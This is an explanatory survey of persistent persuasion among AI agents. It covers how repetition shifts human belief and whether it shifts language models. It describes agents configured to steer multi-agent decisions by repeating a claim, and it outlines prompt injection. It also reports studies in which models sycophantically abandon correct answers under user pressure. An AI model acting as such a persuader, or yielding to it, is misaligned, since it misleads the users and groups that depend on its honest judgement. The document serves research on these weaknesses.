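# Persistent persuasion by AI agents

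## What persistent persuasion is and how influence is measured

Persistent persuasion is the attempt to change others' views by repeating the same claim in ordinary messages. To explain how groups of AI agents are vulnerable to it, Samira Abedini, a researcher and master's student at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, describes a neighbour who keeps claiming that the household next door makes noise at night. The other residents disagree at first, but he keeps trying to convince them. Whether he succeeds depends on how stubborn and well connected he is and how willing the others are to change their minds. The comparison appears in *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem*, the centre's September 2026 release on the science news service idw.

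The weakness matters most when the agents have different owners. Abedini gives the example of an open network where agents from several providers work together, and one provider configures its agent to steer the group's decision toward what that provider wants. In a group planning a trip, for instance, one agent might suggest the same hotel in every round, whatever the others reply. The listeners can also be people, as when AI-run accounts repeat a political claim on a social platform.

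### Agents, networks and listeners

A language-model agent is a language model set up to act over several steps, reading messages and sending its own. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) divides such an agent into a program that calls tools on the user's behalf (a web search, an email account), a task from the user, and a language model that reads content and chooses actions. The model's context is the text it has as input at any moment, and messages from other agents enter it much as web pages and search results do.

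In a multi-agent system, several of these agents exchange messages while they work on one task or share a platform. For example, a developer may have one agent plan a piece of software, a second write the code and a third review it. This division of labour is useful only if the agents revise their assessments when another agent reports something new, so the design requires some openness to influence. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that modern agents often communicate in free-form text, whereas the parts of older distributed systems use rigidly defined interfaces. Free text lets an agent support a claim with arguments and appeals to authority, which it could hardly do through an interface that accepts only a number.

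Researchers describe communication between agents as a network, in which each agent is a node and each link is a channel for messages between two nodes. In a fully connected network, every agent hears every other. In a star-shaped network, a central agent, the hub, is linked to all the others, and each outer agent, or leaf, is linked only to the hub. A source's reach is the number of agents that receive its messages, directly or through others. In a star of six agents, the hub reaches the other five directly. A leaf reaches only the hub directly, and the other four agents receive its claim only if the hub passes it on. A relay is an agent that passes on a persuader's claim without instructions to persuade anyone.

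A message can reach a listener and have little influence on it. The trust weight, w, is the share of its attention that a listener gives to a particular peer, and a listener's trust weights add up to 1. For example, a listener with five peers might give each of them a fifth of its attention, or give half of it to one.

Susceptibility is a property of the listener. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, the paper behind the neighbour example, calculate it from two quantities in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. This is a formula from the social sciences in which each agent's new opinion is a weighted mix of its original view, its current view and its peers' views. Prior attachment, γ, is the strength with which the original view pulls the agent back in every round, from 0 (no pull) to 1 (the agent never leaves it). Inertia, α, is how much of its current view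 the agent keeps from one round to the next, once that pull has taken its share. Susceptibility, ψ, is then

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α).

Susceptibility, ψ, is the share of an agent's settled opinion that comes from its peers. The rest comes from its original view. An agent with prior attachment γ = 0.2 and inertia α = 0.5 has a susceptibility of 0.4/0.6, or about two thirds. If stricter instructions raised its γ to 0.5, its susceptibility would fall to 0.25/0.75, or one third. More inertia also lowers susceptibility, except in an agent with no prior attachment, where ψ is 1 for any α below 1 and inertia only delays the change.

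The same formula also describes the neighbour's stubbornness, since a completely stubborn persuader is an agent with γ = 1. The stubbornness that makes a speaker effective would protect a listener from persuasion.

### What counts as persistent persuasion

A persistent persuader is a source that keeps restating one claim and does not change its position in response to replies. In *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), ten agents spend 16 rounds discussing one factual question, such as who wrote the novel *The Kraken Wakes*. The correct answer is John Wyndham, but one or three of the agents are assigned to argue for Muriel Spark whenever the topic arises. These persuaders can only post messages. They cannot change the other models' weights, read their internal states or control what the other agents write. Abedini and colleagues impose similar limits. Their persuader cannot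 rewrite another agent's instructions, add or cut links between agents, or send messages out of turn, and it does not know the shape of the network.

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) defines successful persuasion between two agents as one transition, in which the listener starts with its own answer and ends with the persuader's. That definition suits a single message, but a persistent persuader addresses a listener that has already heard the claim, may have rejected it, and may since have heard it again from a relay. How the listener's answer changes along the way then matters as much as its first and last answers. In the idw release, Abedini describes earlier work as comparing the answers of the first and last rounds, and says that "the important question for us was what happens in between".

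Prompt injection is different from persuasion. It is an attack that places instructions in material an agent reads, such as a line on a web page telling the agent to send the user's data to a stranger, and the model may follow the line as if the user had written it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) calls the attack indirect when the instructions are in untrusted outside content that the model takes in during normal operation. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) traces the weakness to the shared context. The model processes the developer's instructions, the user's request and outside text as a single sequence, with only textual markers between them, so outside text can pass for an instruction from someone entitled to give one.

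A persuader can succeed without that confusion because it offers claims, which agents are supposed to take into account. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) allows outside content to supply information and even guidance for a task, but holds that an instruction in that content cannot by itself authorise a departure from what the user asked. The claim "Muriel Spark wrote *The Kraken Wakes*" is false, but it answers the question under discussion and does not ask the agent to depart from the user's request. A filter that removed every instruction from incoming text would therefore leave it in.

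An attacker could combine prompt injection with persuasion by using injected instructions to turn one agent into a persistent persuader, which would then try to sway the other agents using only claims. Some messages are also hard to classify. "Change your answer to Muriel Spark" is phrased as an order, but among agents debating an answer it may be little more than emphasis. To tell the two attacks apart, it helps to ask whether success depends on the model giving a stranger's text the authority of the user or developer, which makes it an injection, or on the listener accepting a claim, which makes it persuasion.

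Persuasion is not bad in itself. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. It distinguishes rational persuasion, which has transparent goals and relies on evidence that withstands the listener's scrutiny, from manipulation, which compromises the listener's reasoning. Deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, is a special case of harmful manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise contrasts honest, rational argument with influence that works without the target's full awareness. Persistent persuasion can fall into any of these categories because it is defined by how the speaker behaves over time, whether or not the claim is true.

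A reviewing agent that correctly warns in every round that new code will delete customer records may or may not be a persistent persuader, however often it repeats the warning. If it would drop the warning after seeing the code pass a sound test, its position depends on the replies, and it is honestly insisting on a true claim. If it would keep warning whatever the test showed, it meets the definition even though the claim is true. The transcript may not show which kind of agent it is, because a correct warning seldom meets a good rebuttal. An observer would have to give the agent contrary evidence and see how it responds. The Friedkin–Johnsen model does not distinguish the two cases either. It has no term for truth, so for given weights an agent with γ = 1 pulls its peers as hard towards a right answer as towards a wrong one.

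A harder case is an agent that gives a new argument each time. Suppose the agent arguing for Muriel Spark cites a library catalogue in the first round, a half-remembered review in the second and the style of the prose in the third. This is still persistent persuasion, because the agent keeps defending the same claim. But a listener that gives way may have responded to a new argument and not to the repetition. Experiments on groups of agents often don't separate these two effects. Abedini and colleagues, for example, instruct their persuader to keep defending its answer while rebutting its peers, which produces new text in every round. To isolate the effect of repetition, an experimenter has to keep the content of the messages constant.

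Campaigns aimed at people may vary their message on purpose. *The next generation of disinformation* (idw, 2026) reports that researchers define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that can keep lasting identities and memory, and coordinate towards shared objectives while varying tone and content. Readers could see the same claim from many of these agents, worded differently each time.

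### Recording a change of view

To tell whether a persuader has influenced a listener, a researcher needs to measure the listener's stance before and after. A stance is a position on a claim, usually expressed as a number from 0 (rejects it) to 1 (accepts it).

The most direct method is to ask for a rating. People can rate how true a statement seems to them, and models can do something similar. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), debating models label their replies on a four-step scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. A separate model then grades the text of each reply on the same scale without seeing the label, because the label and the text can differ.

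A choice between fixed answers leaves less room for interpretation. In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) ask an agent to pick one of two opposed positions before it reads a persuasive argument, soon after, and again after eight unrelated questions and answers. The persuasion has persisted if the agent switches and still holds its new position at the end, and has faded if the agent returns to its first choice.

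When a question has one correct answer, researchers can also measure how often persuasion leads agents away from it. Abedini and colleagues use the attack success rate, which is the share of honest agents that start with the right answer and end with a wrong one because of the persuader. To attribute the change to the persuader, they count only questions that every honest agent answers correctly in the final round of a discussion without a persuader.

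Probabilities record changes that answers miss, because a listener can move a long way towards another answer before it switches. In the same experiments, each agent writes down a probability for each of five options in every round, for example 0.1, 0.8, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.04. If the second figure dropped from 0.8 to 0.55, the agent's answer would not change, but the persuader would have made progress. A researcher can also read probabilities from the model itself, which assigns one to each possible next piece of text before it produces any. Qian does this for open-weight models, whose internal numbers the developers have published. The two kinds of probability need not agree, since the agent generates the written one as text, while the internal one measures how likely a word is to come next and not, strictly, whether the claim is true.

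An agent's later behaviour is the least direct measure of influence, though it may be the one that matters most to users. Jeong and colleagues follow the persuasion with an unrelated task, such as writing code or researching ways to quit smoking, and log the agent's searches, site visits and revisions. They compare this log with one from an agent that had a neutral conversation with the same number of turns, since any earlier text in the context can affect what a model does next.

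Measuring changes in answers requires a similar control, because models sometimes change their answers just because they are asked again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) runs parallel conditions in which an agent either reconsiders alone or sees material from its peers. Its strict measure of conformity includes only agents whose answers stay the same when they reconsider alone.

A listener can agree outwardly without changing its belief, because its message to a group is also a reply to that group, and it may endorse a claim to go along with the others. It can also adopt the claim without ever endorsing it aloud.

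Social psychologists call outward change compliance and inward change acceptance, and Huang and colleagues record both. They have a model label each public message as endorsing, rejecting, hedging on or ignoring the false claim. After every round, they also ask each honest agent the factual question in a separate call, and the other agents never see the answer. The call has to include the recent discussion because the persuader acts only through text, and a fresh copy of the model without that text would not have been exposed to the claim. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looks for traces of an agent's original view in the model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing words.

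Even activations do not show belief in the human sense. *Silent Dissent* therefore uses the term "represented premise", and *Reasoning or Rambling?* defines persuasion by answers because language models lack human-like mental states. Qian concludes that no label, reply text or changed answer is enough on its own to establish an underlying belief. The phrase "changed its mind" is therefore shorthand for a change in one of these records, and two experiments that use it may have measured quite different things.

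## Why repeated claims seem truer to people

People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before, even if the repetition adds no new evidence. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Experimenters measure it by repeating a sentence word for word and comparing its truth ratings with those of new sentences.

### The first experiment and the size of the effect

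Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, were the first to report the effect. They asked college students to rate how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. The researchers chose plausible statements that few students would know, from fields such as politics, sports and the arts. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, give as examples "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", which is true, and "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials", which is false. The students returned two weeks later, and again two weeks after that. Some statements appeared in all three sessions and others in only one. Ratings of the repeated statements rose from session to session, whether they were true or false, while ratings of the other statements did not change.

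Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, ran a larger test, with a plan that a journal had reviewed in advance. They analysed truth ratings from 567 people, collected immediately after the first reading and one day, one week and one month later. Repeated statements averaged 4.52 and new ones 4.14, and the effect appeared at all four intervals.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent pooled estimate, based on 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings on a six-point scale typically spread about one point either side of the average, repetition would raise a statement's average rating by a little over a third of a point. The effect is small and varies a good deal between studies.

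The estimate already includes a correction for missing results. Small studies with weak or null findings seem to be underrepresented in the literature, and an earlier review found that 96% of studies on the effect reported statistically significant results. Ye and colleagues rated only 43 of the 182 studies as having a low risk of bias, mainly because the others had not preregistered their analysis plans. But the effects in those 43 studies did not differ reliably from those in the rest.

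### The fluency explanation

The most common explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. Reading a sentence leaves a trace in memory that makes the same sentence easier to process the next time. In everyday life, ease and truth often go together, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. They do this even when a sentence is easy only because they have read it before, since they notice the ease but not its cause.

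If this account is right, anything that makes a sentence easier to process should also make it seem truer, even the first time people read or hear it. Experiments have found this effect for legible type, clear speech and rhyme. The account also implies that the effect depends on what people have learned to associate with easy processing. Ye and colleagues cite work in which participants learned to associate it with falsehood and then judged repeated statements less true than new ones.

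In a newer explanation, the referential theory, repetition makes a claim seem truer by strengthening the links between its concepts in memory. For example, "sailor" and "secretary" lack the strong link that "student" and "teacher" have. Reading a sentence about a sailor and a secretary creates a link between them, and rereading it strengthens that link, so the sentence fits together better and is easier to process. This theory is compatible with the fluency explanation, since stronger links could be one source of fluency.

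Both explanations suggest that a paraphrase should work about as well as an exact copy if the meaning stays the same. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two. This finding is relevant to a persuader who rewords the claim in every round, but the evidence is thin because only 16 of their 366 effect estimates came from reworded statements.

The illusory truth effect resembles the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like a neutral, unfamiliar thing more after seeing it repeatedly. If repetition only makes people like a sentence more, its truth rating might rise along with every other rating. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) point out in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, a paper mainly about language models, that most studies can't rule this out because they collect only truth ratings.

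*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) separated the two effects in an experiment on 1,000 people in the United Kingdom. Each person rated two sets of 32 statements, and half of the second set had appeared in the first. Each rating measured how true, interesting, cheerful or important a statement was. People rated statements 0.26 points truer on a six-point scale if they had earlier rated them on a different quality. Ratings of interest, cheerfulness and importance did not reliably change, which suggests that the effect is specific to truth.

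The gain also depended on how true a statement seemed to begin with. Griffin and colleagues fitted a line to the results,

r′ = r + 0.26 − 0.15 (r − 3.5),

where r is the average truth rating without earlier exposure and r′ the average with it. The midpoint of the scale is 3.5. A statement that started at 2.5 would gain 0.41 points, and one that started at 4.5 would gain only 0.11. Repetition therefore did the most for statements that people initially doubted.

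### How much each repetition adds

Most experiments repeat a statement three times or fewer, while an advertiser or a politician may repeat one dozens of times. Hassan and Barber showed people statements up to 27 times. Participants read trivia such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days" on a screen for four seconds each and rated how interesting each item was. A week later, they rated the truth of the old statements and of new ones from 1 to 6. The average ratings were as follows.

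| Earlier exposures | Experiment 1 (51 people) | Experiment 2 (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, 27 exposures raised the average rating by 1.23 points. The first exposure raised it by 0.62 points, about half the total, and the first nine together raised it by 1.14 points, or 93% of the total. The next 18 exposures added 0.09 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

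Hassan and Barber call the relationship logarithmic because a logarithmic curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line. They added one to every exposure count before taking the logarithm so that they could include statements with no earlier exposure. On such a curve, the rating rises by the same amount each time the adjusted count doubles, so the changes from 0 to 1 exposure, from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 7 should be equal. In the first experiment, the changes were 0.51, 0.24 and −0.02. The averages are uncertain with so few people, but the first exposure seems to have mattered even more than a logarithmic curve implies.

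These figures suggest that a persuader with a fixed number of messages would do better to reach more people than to repeat a claim to one person. Sending 27 messages to one person would raise that person's rating by 1.23 points, while sending one message to each of 27 people would raise every rating by 0.62 points. This comparison assumes that a claim in an argument works like trivia on a screen, but nobody in these experiments was arguing for anything. All the statements were also true, since Hassan and Barber did not want to leave participants with false beliefs.

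Timing may also change the curve. Participants in the second experiment saw all the repetitions in one session of about an hour. Research on the brain's response to repeated stimuli suggests that repetitions spread over a longer time might have a larger effect, and Hassan and Barber mention preliminary results of their own that suggest the same.

### Knowledge, implausibility and false headlines

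Knowing the right answer does not reliably protect people from the effect of repetition. In a 2015 study by Lisa Fazio and colleagues, which Hassan and Barber summarise, repetition made statements seem truer even when they contradicted what participants knew, such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard" (it is the cheetah). Ye and colleagues cite studies in which the effect persisted even when participants had an incentive to be accurate.

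The evidence on implausible statements is less consistent. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2020) conclude that repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements. However, Ye and colleagues cite other work in which repetition did not reliably make extremely implausible claims seem truer. Hassan and Barber give "The earth is a perfect square" as an example of a highly implausible statement from this line of research.

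People may still reject a claim after repetition raises its truth rating. In the experiment by Griffin and colleagues, participants gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 2.0 out of 6. According to the fitted line, earlier exposure would raise this to about 2.5, still well below the midpoint.

Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) used actual false headlines from the 2016 US presidential election, which are closer to what a real persuader might spread. According to Hassan and Barber's summary, the more often people had seen a headline, the more likely they were to believe it. This held for headlines that carried a fact-checking warning and for those that conflicted with the reader's own politics.

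Across many studies, though, the effect is weaker for headlines than for trivia. Ye and colleagues estimate it at 0.17 standard deviations for headlines and 0.41 for standard statements such as trivia and general knowledge. They suggest that this is because researchers usually choose trivia that people can't easily judge, while real headlines are often less ambiguous, and because the look of a social media post may make readers more wary. Repetition can also make people more willing to share a false headline.

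Researchers have studied contested opinions much less. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* notes that most studies use trivia, and the 2026 meta-analysis has 309 effect estimates for standard statements, 43 for headlines and 12 for claims, a category that includes opinions. The estimate for claims is 0.47 standard deviations, but with so few results it could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.20 and 0.73. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a paper on how repetition affects opinions, traces this work back to a study by Arkes and colleagues of social and political statements. The effect seems to extend to opinions, but someone who rates an opinion as truer would not necessarily vote for it or defend it against someone else.

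### One voice mistaken for many

Repetition can also mislead people about how many others hold a view. Suppose one graduate student keeps telling her department's staff that she wants more courses. The staff may conclude that students in general want them, although they have heard this only from her. The example comes from *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007), which reports six experiments testing the idea.

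In the first, 177 students read comments that supposedly came from a discussion among five New Jersey homeowners about preserving open space. Some read one comment by a homeowner called Jim, others read three by Jim, and the rest read the same three comments attributed to Jim, Mark and John. The students then estimated what share of the state's homeowners supported preserving open space. Their average estimates were 57% after one comment, 66% after three by Jim and 72% after three by different people.

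Weaver and colleagues report that one person's repetition had, on average, 90% of the influence of three people. This figure is easy to misread because it appears to compare the estimates themselves (66 is about 91% of 72), and by that measure Jim's single comment already reaches 79%. Jim's repetition raised the estimate by 9 percentage points, from 57% after his single comment to 66%, while adding two more speakers raised it by 15 points, to 72%. On this question, repetition by one person had about 60% of the effect of adding two more people.

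The proportion varied between experiments. In the second, 60 students played consultants to the music company Napster. They read employees' comments in favour of hiring a chief executive from outside, then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to recommend it. The average was 3.45 after one comment and 4.55 after three, whether the three came from one employee or from three. The groups were small, so the exact tie may be luck. When Weaver and colleagues combined the experiments that included both conditions, they found that three speakers had more influence than one speaker repeating himself.

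Students might have reasoned that Jim would not keep repeating his opinion unless he knew that others agreed. To rule this out, Weaver and colleagues told 305 participants that a member of a fictitious Belgian party had sent one email in favour of a more moderate policy. Some saw the email once, and others saw it printed three times on the page, apparently because of a software error. The extra copies added no information about the party, but they raised the average estimate of support from 38% to 44%. The difference remained among participants who noticed that the copies were identical and came from one person.

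Weaver and colleagues attribute the result to familiarity. An opinion that comes to mind easily feels like one heard often, and people usually hear an opinion often because many people hold it. In another experiment, students who had read Jim's opinion three times were quicker to recognise related words such as "tree" and "nature", a sign that the topic was more active in their memory. But the quicker responses accounted for only a small part of the higher estimates. The statistical link between repetition and estimated support fell from 0.17 to 0.14 once the researchers controlled for response speed.

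People who already knew where a group stood could resist the effect. When the email writer belonged to the unfamiliar Belgian party, three similar comments raised the estimated support for moderation on abortion from 43% to 63%. When the writer was a US Republican, the estimate was 43% after one comment and 39% after three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The participants were Harvard students, who knew that a moderate position was unusual in that party.

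This protection did not last long. In the final experiment, Princeton students read either one or three statements by a fellow student in favor of adding professional schools, an idea they knew was unpopular on campus. Those who estimated student support right after reading gave no higher figure after three statements than after one. Among those who first spent about five minutes on an unrelated science article, the average estimate on a seven-point scale was 4.37 after three statements and 3.55 after one. These students had apparently kept the sense of familiarity but lost track of its source.

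These experiments concern apparent consensus, the impression that many independent people hold a view. They did not measure whether participants changed their own opinions. Weaver and colleagues describe an earlier study that measured persuasion directly (Harkins and Petty, 1981). Students who read three arguments for compulsory exams from one fellow student were no more persuaded than students who read one argument. Those students probably already suspected that their peers opposed the exams, which may have helped them discount the repetition. Apparent consensus could still affect belief indirectly, because people often treat agreement among others as evidence that a claim is true.

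### When repetition stops helping or backfires

Repetition can annoy people or make them suspicious. Advertising researchers distinguish between wear-in, when repeated exposure improves the response to an advertisement, and wear-out, when further exposure does nothing or makes the response worse. A meta-analysis cited by Hassan and Barber found that attitudes improved for up to about ten exposures and then declined. The mere exposure effect follows a similar curve but peaks at about 62 repetitions. Hassan and Barber saw no decline in truth ratings, but they tested only up to 27 repetitions.

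Political slogans may also lose credibility if repeated too often. In *Wiederholung und Wahrheit* ("Repetition and truth"), Koch and Zerback showed people several campaign slogans and varied how often one of them appeared. Repetition made the slogan more credible only to people who already knew something about the topic, and there were signs that credibility rose and then fell with more repetition.

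Hassan and Barber describe another experiment by the same researchers that helps explain why. Participants read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme, which makes small loans to poor people. The claim that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations appeared one, three, five or seven times. The researchers used a statistical model to separate two opposing effects. Repetition itself made the claim more believable, but it also led readers to see an attempt to persuade them and to trust the speaker less, which made them believe the claim less.

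A persistent persuader is in much the same position as the founder in that interview, because listeners can see that one source keeps repeating one claim, which can make them suspicious. Trivia on a screen does not arouse this suspicion, so the steady gains in the trivia experiments probably overstate what open insistence can achieve. However, *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility (2025)* concludes from four preregistered experiments that people find a source more credible when it repeats statements. The two findings may be compatible if people lose trust in a source only once they suspect its motives.

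It is hard to say how many repetitions it takes for listeners to turn against a speaker. Koch (2017) observes in *A repetition-frequency-model of persuasive communication* that media researchers usually show participants a persuasive message only once, although people outside the laboratory encounter the same messages repeatedly.

### Warnings and accuracy prompts

One of the more effective defences is to have people judge whether a claim is true when they first meet it. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, the illusory truth effect was 0.47 standard deviations after passive reading and 0.42 after an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting a statement was. It was only 0.10, not reliably different from zero, when participants had first judged the statements for truth. Griffin and colleagues also found no increase in perceived truth for statements that people had rated for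 truth the first time.

When people have to judge whether a claim is true, they probably compare it with what they know and rely less on how easy it is to read. The benefit of judging seems to fade after about two days. Hasher and colleagues held their sessions two weeks apart, which would explain why they found that repetition made statements seem truer even though their students judged the truth of every statement in every session.

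In the pooled results, a general warning that some statements may be false did not reliably reduce the effect of repetition, whether it came before the first exposure or before the final rating. Information about particular statements worked much better. When a statement was marked as false at first exposure, people later rated it as less true than statements they had never seen.

Of these cues, delayed feedback, which told participants afterwards which statements were false, had the largest effect. Identifying an unreliable source, for example by saying that every statement in a female voice was false, also reversed the usual result. Short labels attached to the statements had no reliable effect. These comparisons each rest on few estimates (five for labels and seven for delayed feedback), so the ranking could change. A warning about a source may help only if people remember it when they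 next meet the claim, and Weaver's Princeton students lost their protection within minutes.

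## Whether repetition moves language models

A language model can encounter a repeated claim in its current conversation, in documents it retrieves, or in its training data. Repetition works differently in each, and its effect can last for a single reply or for as long as people use the model.

A model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change during a conversation. A repeated claim affects the model only as text in the context, where each copy can change the probabilities of the words that come next. Griffin and colleagues considered showing GPT-3 a statement in one prompt and testing it in another, but rejected the idea because the model has no memory of the first prompt when it processes the second. A repeated message therefore has an effect only while it stays in the context, or while a summary or saved note brings it back.

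With retrieval, a search tool first selects pages and places excerpts from them in the model's context. A claim that appears on many pages is more likely to be among the excerpts, and several excerpts that agree may outweigh one that contradicts them. The excerpts affect only the conversation that contains them, but the next user who asks the same question may trigger the same search, so the claim can keep returning for as long as the pages stay in the search index.

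Training adjusts a model's weights to predict text, so each copy of a claim can push them a little further towards reproducing it, unless the developer removes duplicates first. This effect would be present in every conversation and last until further training changed it. Griffin and colleagues compare it to facts that people learn at school.

### Repeated statements in a conversation

Griffin and colleagues ran the first direct test in 2023, giving GPT-3 the same rating task as their human participants. They first asked it to rate 32 statements, then listed those ratings in a second prompt and asked for new ratings. Earlier exposure raised truth ratings by 0.54 points at the midpoint of the six-point scale, about twice the 0.26-point rise in people. As with people, only the truth ratings reliably rose.

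That version of GPT-3 is long out of use, and Bouleimen and colleagues found that newer models don't all behave like it. They tested GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and three small open-weight models: Gemma-3-4b-it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model played a social media user and saw five news feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 appeared once each. For each post, the model chose to share it, comment on it or do nothing.

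In the same conversation, the model then rated four statements from 1 to 7, the repeated one and three new ones. Depending on the run, it rated how true, important, interesting or cheerful they were. The researchers used the 100 statements that Griffin and colleagues had written, with ten sets of surrounding posts for each, and collected 336,000 ratings. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

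| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Cheerfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

GPT-5-nano rated repeated statements as less interesting and slightly less cheerful, but its truth and importance ratings did not detectably change. Llama rated them slightly truer but lower on everything else. Qwen's truth ratings rose the most of any model's, but its importance ratings rose even more, so Bouleimen and colleagues attribute the result to mere exposure. They conclude that only Gemma shows a clear illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings.

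The case for Gemma is weaker than that label suggests, because all of Gemma's ratings rose, whereas GPT-3's other ratings had not. The gap between truth and importance also depends on how they are compared. The figures in the table are averages over all statements. For a statement that starts at the midpoint of the scale, the researchers estimated that Gemma's gain was 0.87 for truth and 0.88 for importance at the higher of two randomness settings. The averages differ because the gain shrinks as the starting rating rises, and Gemma's importance ratings seem to have started higher than its truth ratings.

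For truth, the estimate for Gemma is

r′ = r + 0.87 − 0.37 (r − 4),

where r and r′ are again the average ratings without and with repetition. A statement that started at 2 would gain about 1.6 points, and one that started at 6 would gain about 0.1. As in people, repetition does most for the statements that seemed least true.

The experiment is smaller than it looks, because many of its 336,000 ratings are near copies of one another. The researchers ran every combination three times and got practically identical answers, even at the higher randomness setting. Repetition, the quality rated and the choice of model together explained only 6.4% of the variation in ratings. Differences between statements accounted for 24.3%, and differences in the surrounding posts for 25.3%, so the same claim could get quite a different rating in another feed.

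The experiment compares five exposures with none, so it can't show how much each repetition adds. The models also reacted to the posts, and their reactions stayed in the context. In a sample conversation in the paper, the model shares the repeated statement twice before rating it, so its rating could partly reflect its own earlier endorsements.

### When a user insists on a false answer

A user who insists on a claim puts more pressure on a model than a post in a feed does. FARM, by Xu and colleagues, was an early test of this pressure. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) describes it as presenting a model with persuasive misinformation about factual questions that the model has first answered correctly.

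*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) repeats the test with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. A simulated user pushed an answer three times. When the user simply repeated the answer, the models adopted it in 15.0% of cases, compared with 12.9% for fallacious arguments and 13.2% for emotional appeals.

Of the 2,453 cases in which a model ended with the answer it was pushed toward, the model switched after the first push in 84.0%, after the second in 9.3%, and after the third in 6.6%. People's truth ratings also rise most at the first exposure, but the similarity may be superficial, because the easy cases switch at the first push and only harder ones remain for the second and third.

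In other tests, later turns had a larger effect. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that several rounds of a wrong opinion changed more answers than one round in all three models tested. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports that, on medical questions, models gave in to users who offered no evidence in 1.99% of single-turn trials and 8.69% of multi-turn trials. When the user cited several fake sources, the single-turn rate rose to 3.08% but the multi-turn rate fell to 5.67%. Invented evidence may give a model something specific to dispute over several turns, though these percentages alone aren't enough to establish that.

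*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) comes closest to testing a persistent persuader. After GPT-4o, a model from 2024, made a correct medical decision, a user applied the same pressure for ten rounds. When the model changed its answer, it typically first did so around the fourth to sixth round, though the user had given it no new information. Bare disagreement changed the most answers (22.7%), but the model usually returned to its original answer after about one round. Naming a particular wrong answer changed fewer answers, but the changes lasted longer and led to the lowest final accuracy (84.1%).

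A test with only three pushes would have missed most of those changes. The two studies also differ in their questions and models, so they can't show whether a model that keeps its answer after the first push will still keep it after the tenth. They suggest that a persuader is more likely to succeed if it names the answer it wants, since plain disagreement doesn't give the model a specific alternative to adopt.

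Models have more trouble resisting a user who changes tactics. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. A user insisted on one of five false claims, such as that the Earth is flat or that 2 + 2 = 5, and tried 20 strategies in one conversation. The researchers got every model to give up its position, the earlier ones typically within three to eight turns.

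Some of the newer models resisted appeals to friendship and trust that had worked on their predecessors, but gave way later to philosophical arguments that a model can't know anything it learned from text. However, Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it did so in at least one of five runs, even if it only suspended judgement. Their results show that a determined user can get a model to give way, but are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would.

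Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied opinions rather than facts in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked models about moral dilemmas and about whether to answer potentially unsafe requests, then had each model discuss the subject with another model for up to ten rounds. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after a two-sided debate, and in 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with relevant facts. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its position much less often, in 24.9% and 27.2% of cases respectively.

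The models' stated positions moved early in the conversation, while their behaviour changed more gradually. The researchers measured behaviour by the actions a model chose in a task, such as which tool it used. These choices moved further from the model's original position as the rounds went on. A test that measures only stated opinions could therefore miss part of a long conversation's effect.

Reading had a smaller effect than discussion. After reading long texts by political and historical figures, Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%. To find the cause, Geng and colleagues blacked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question. This did not consistently reduce the change, so the models were probably responding more to the text's general outlook than to any claim it repeated.

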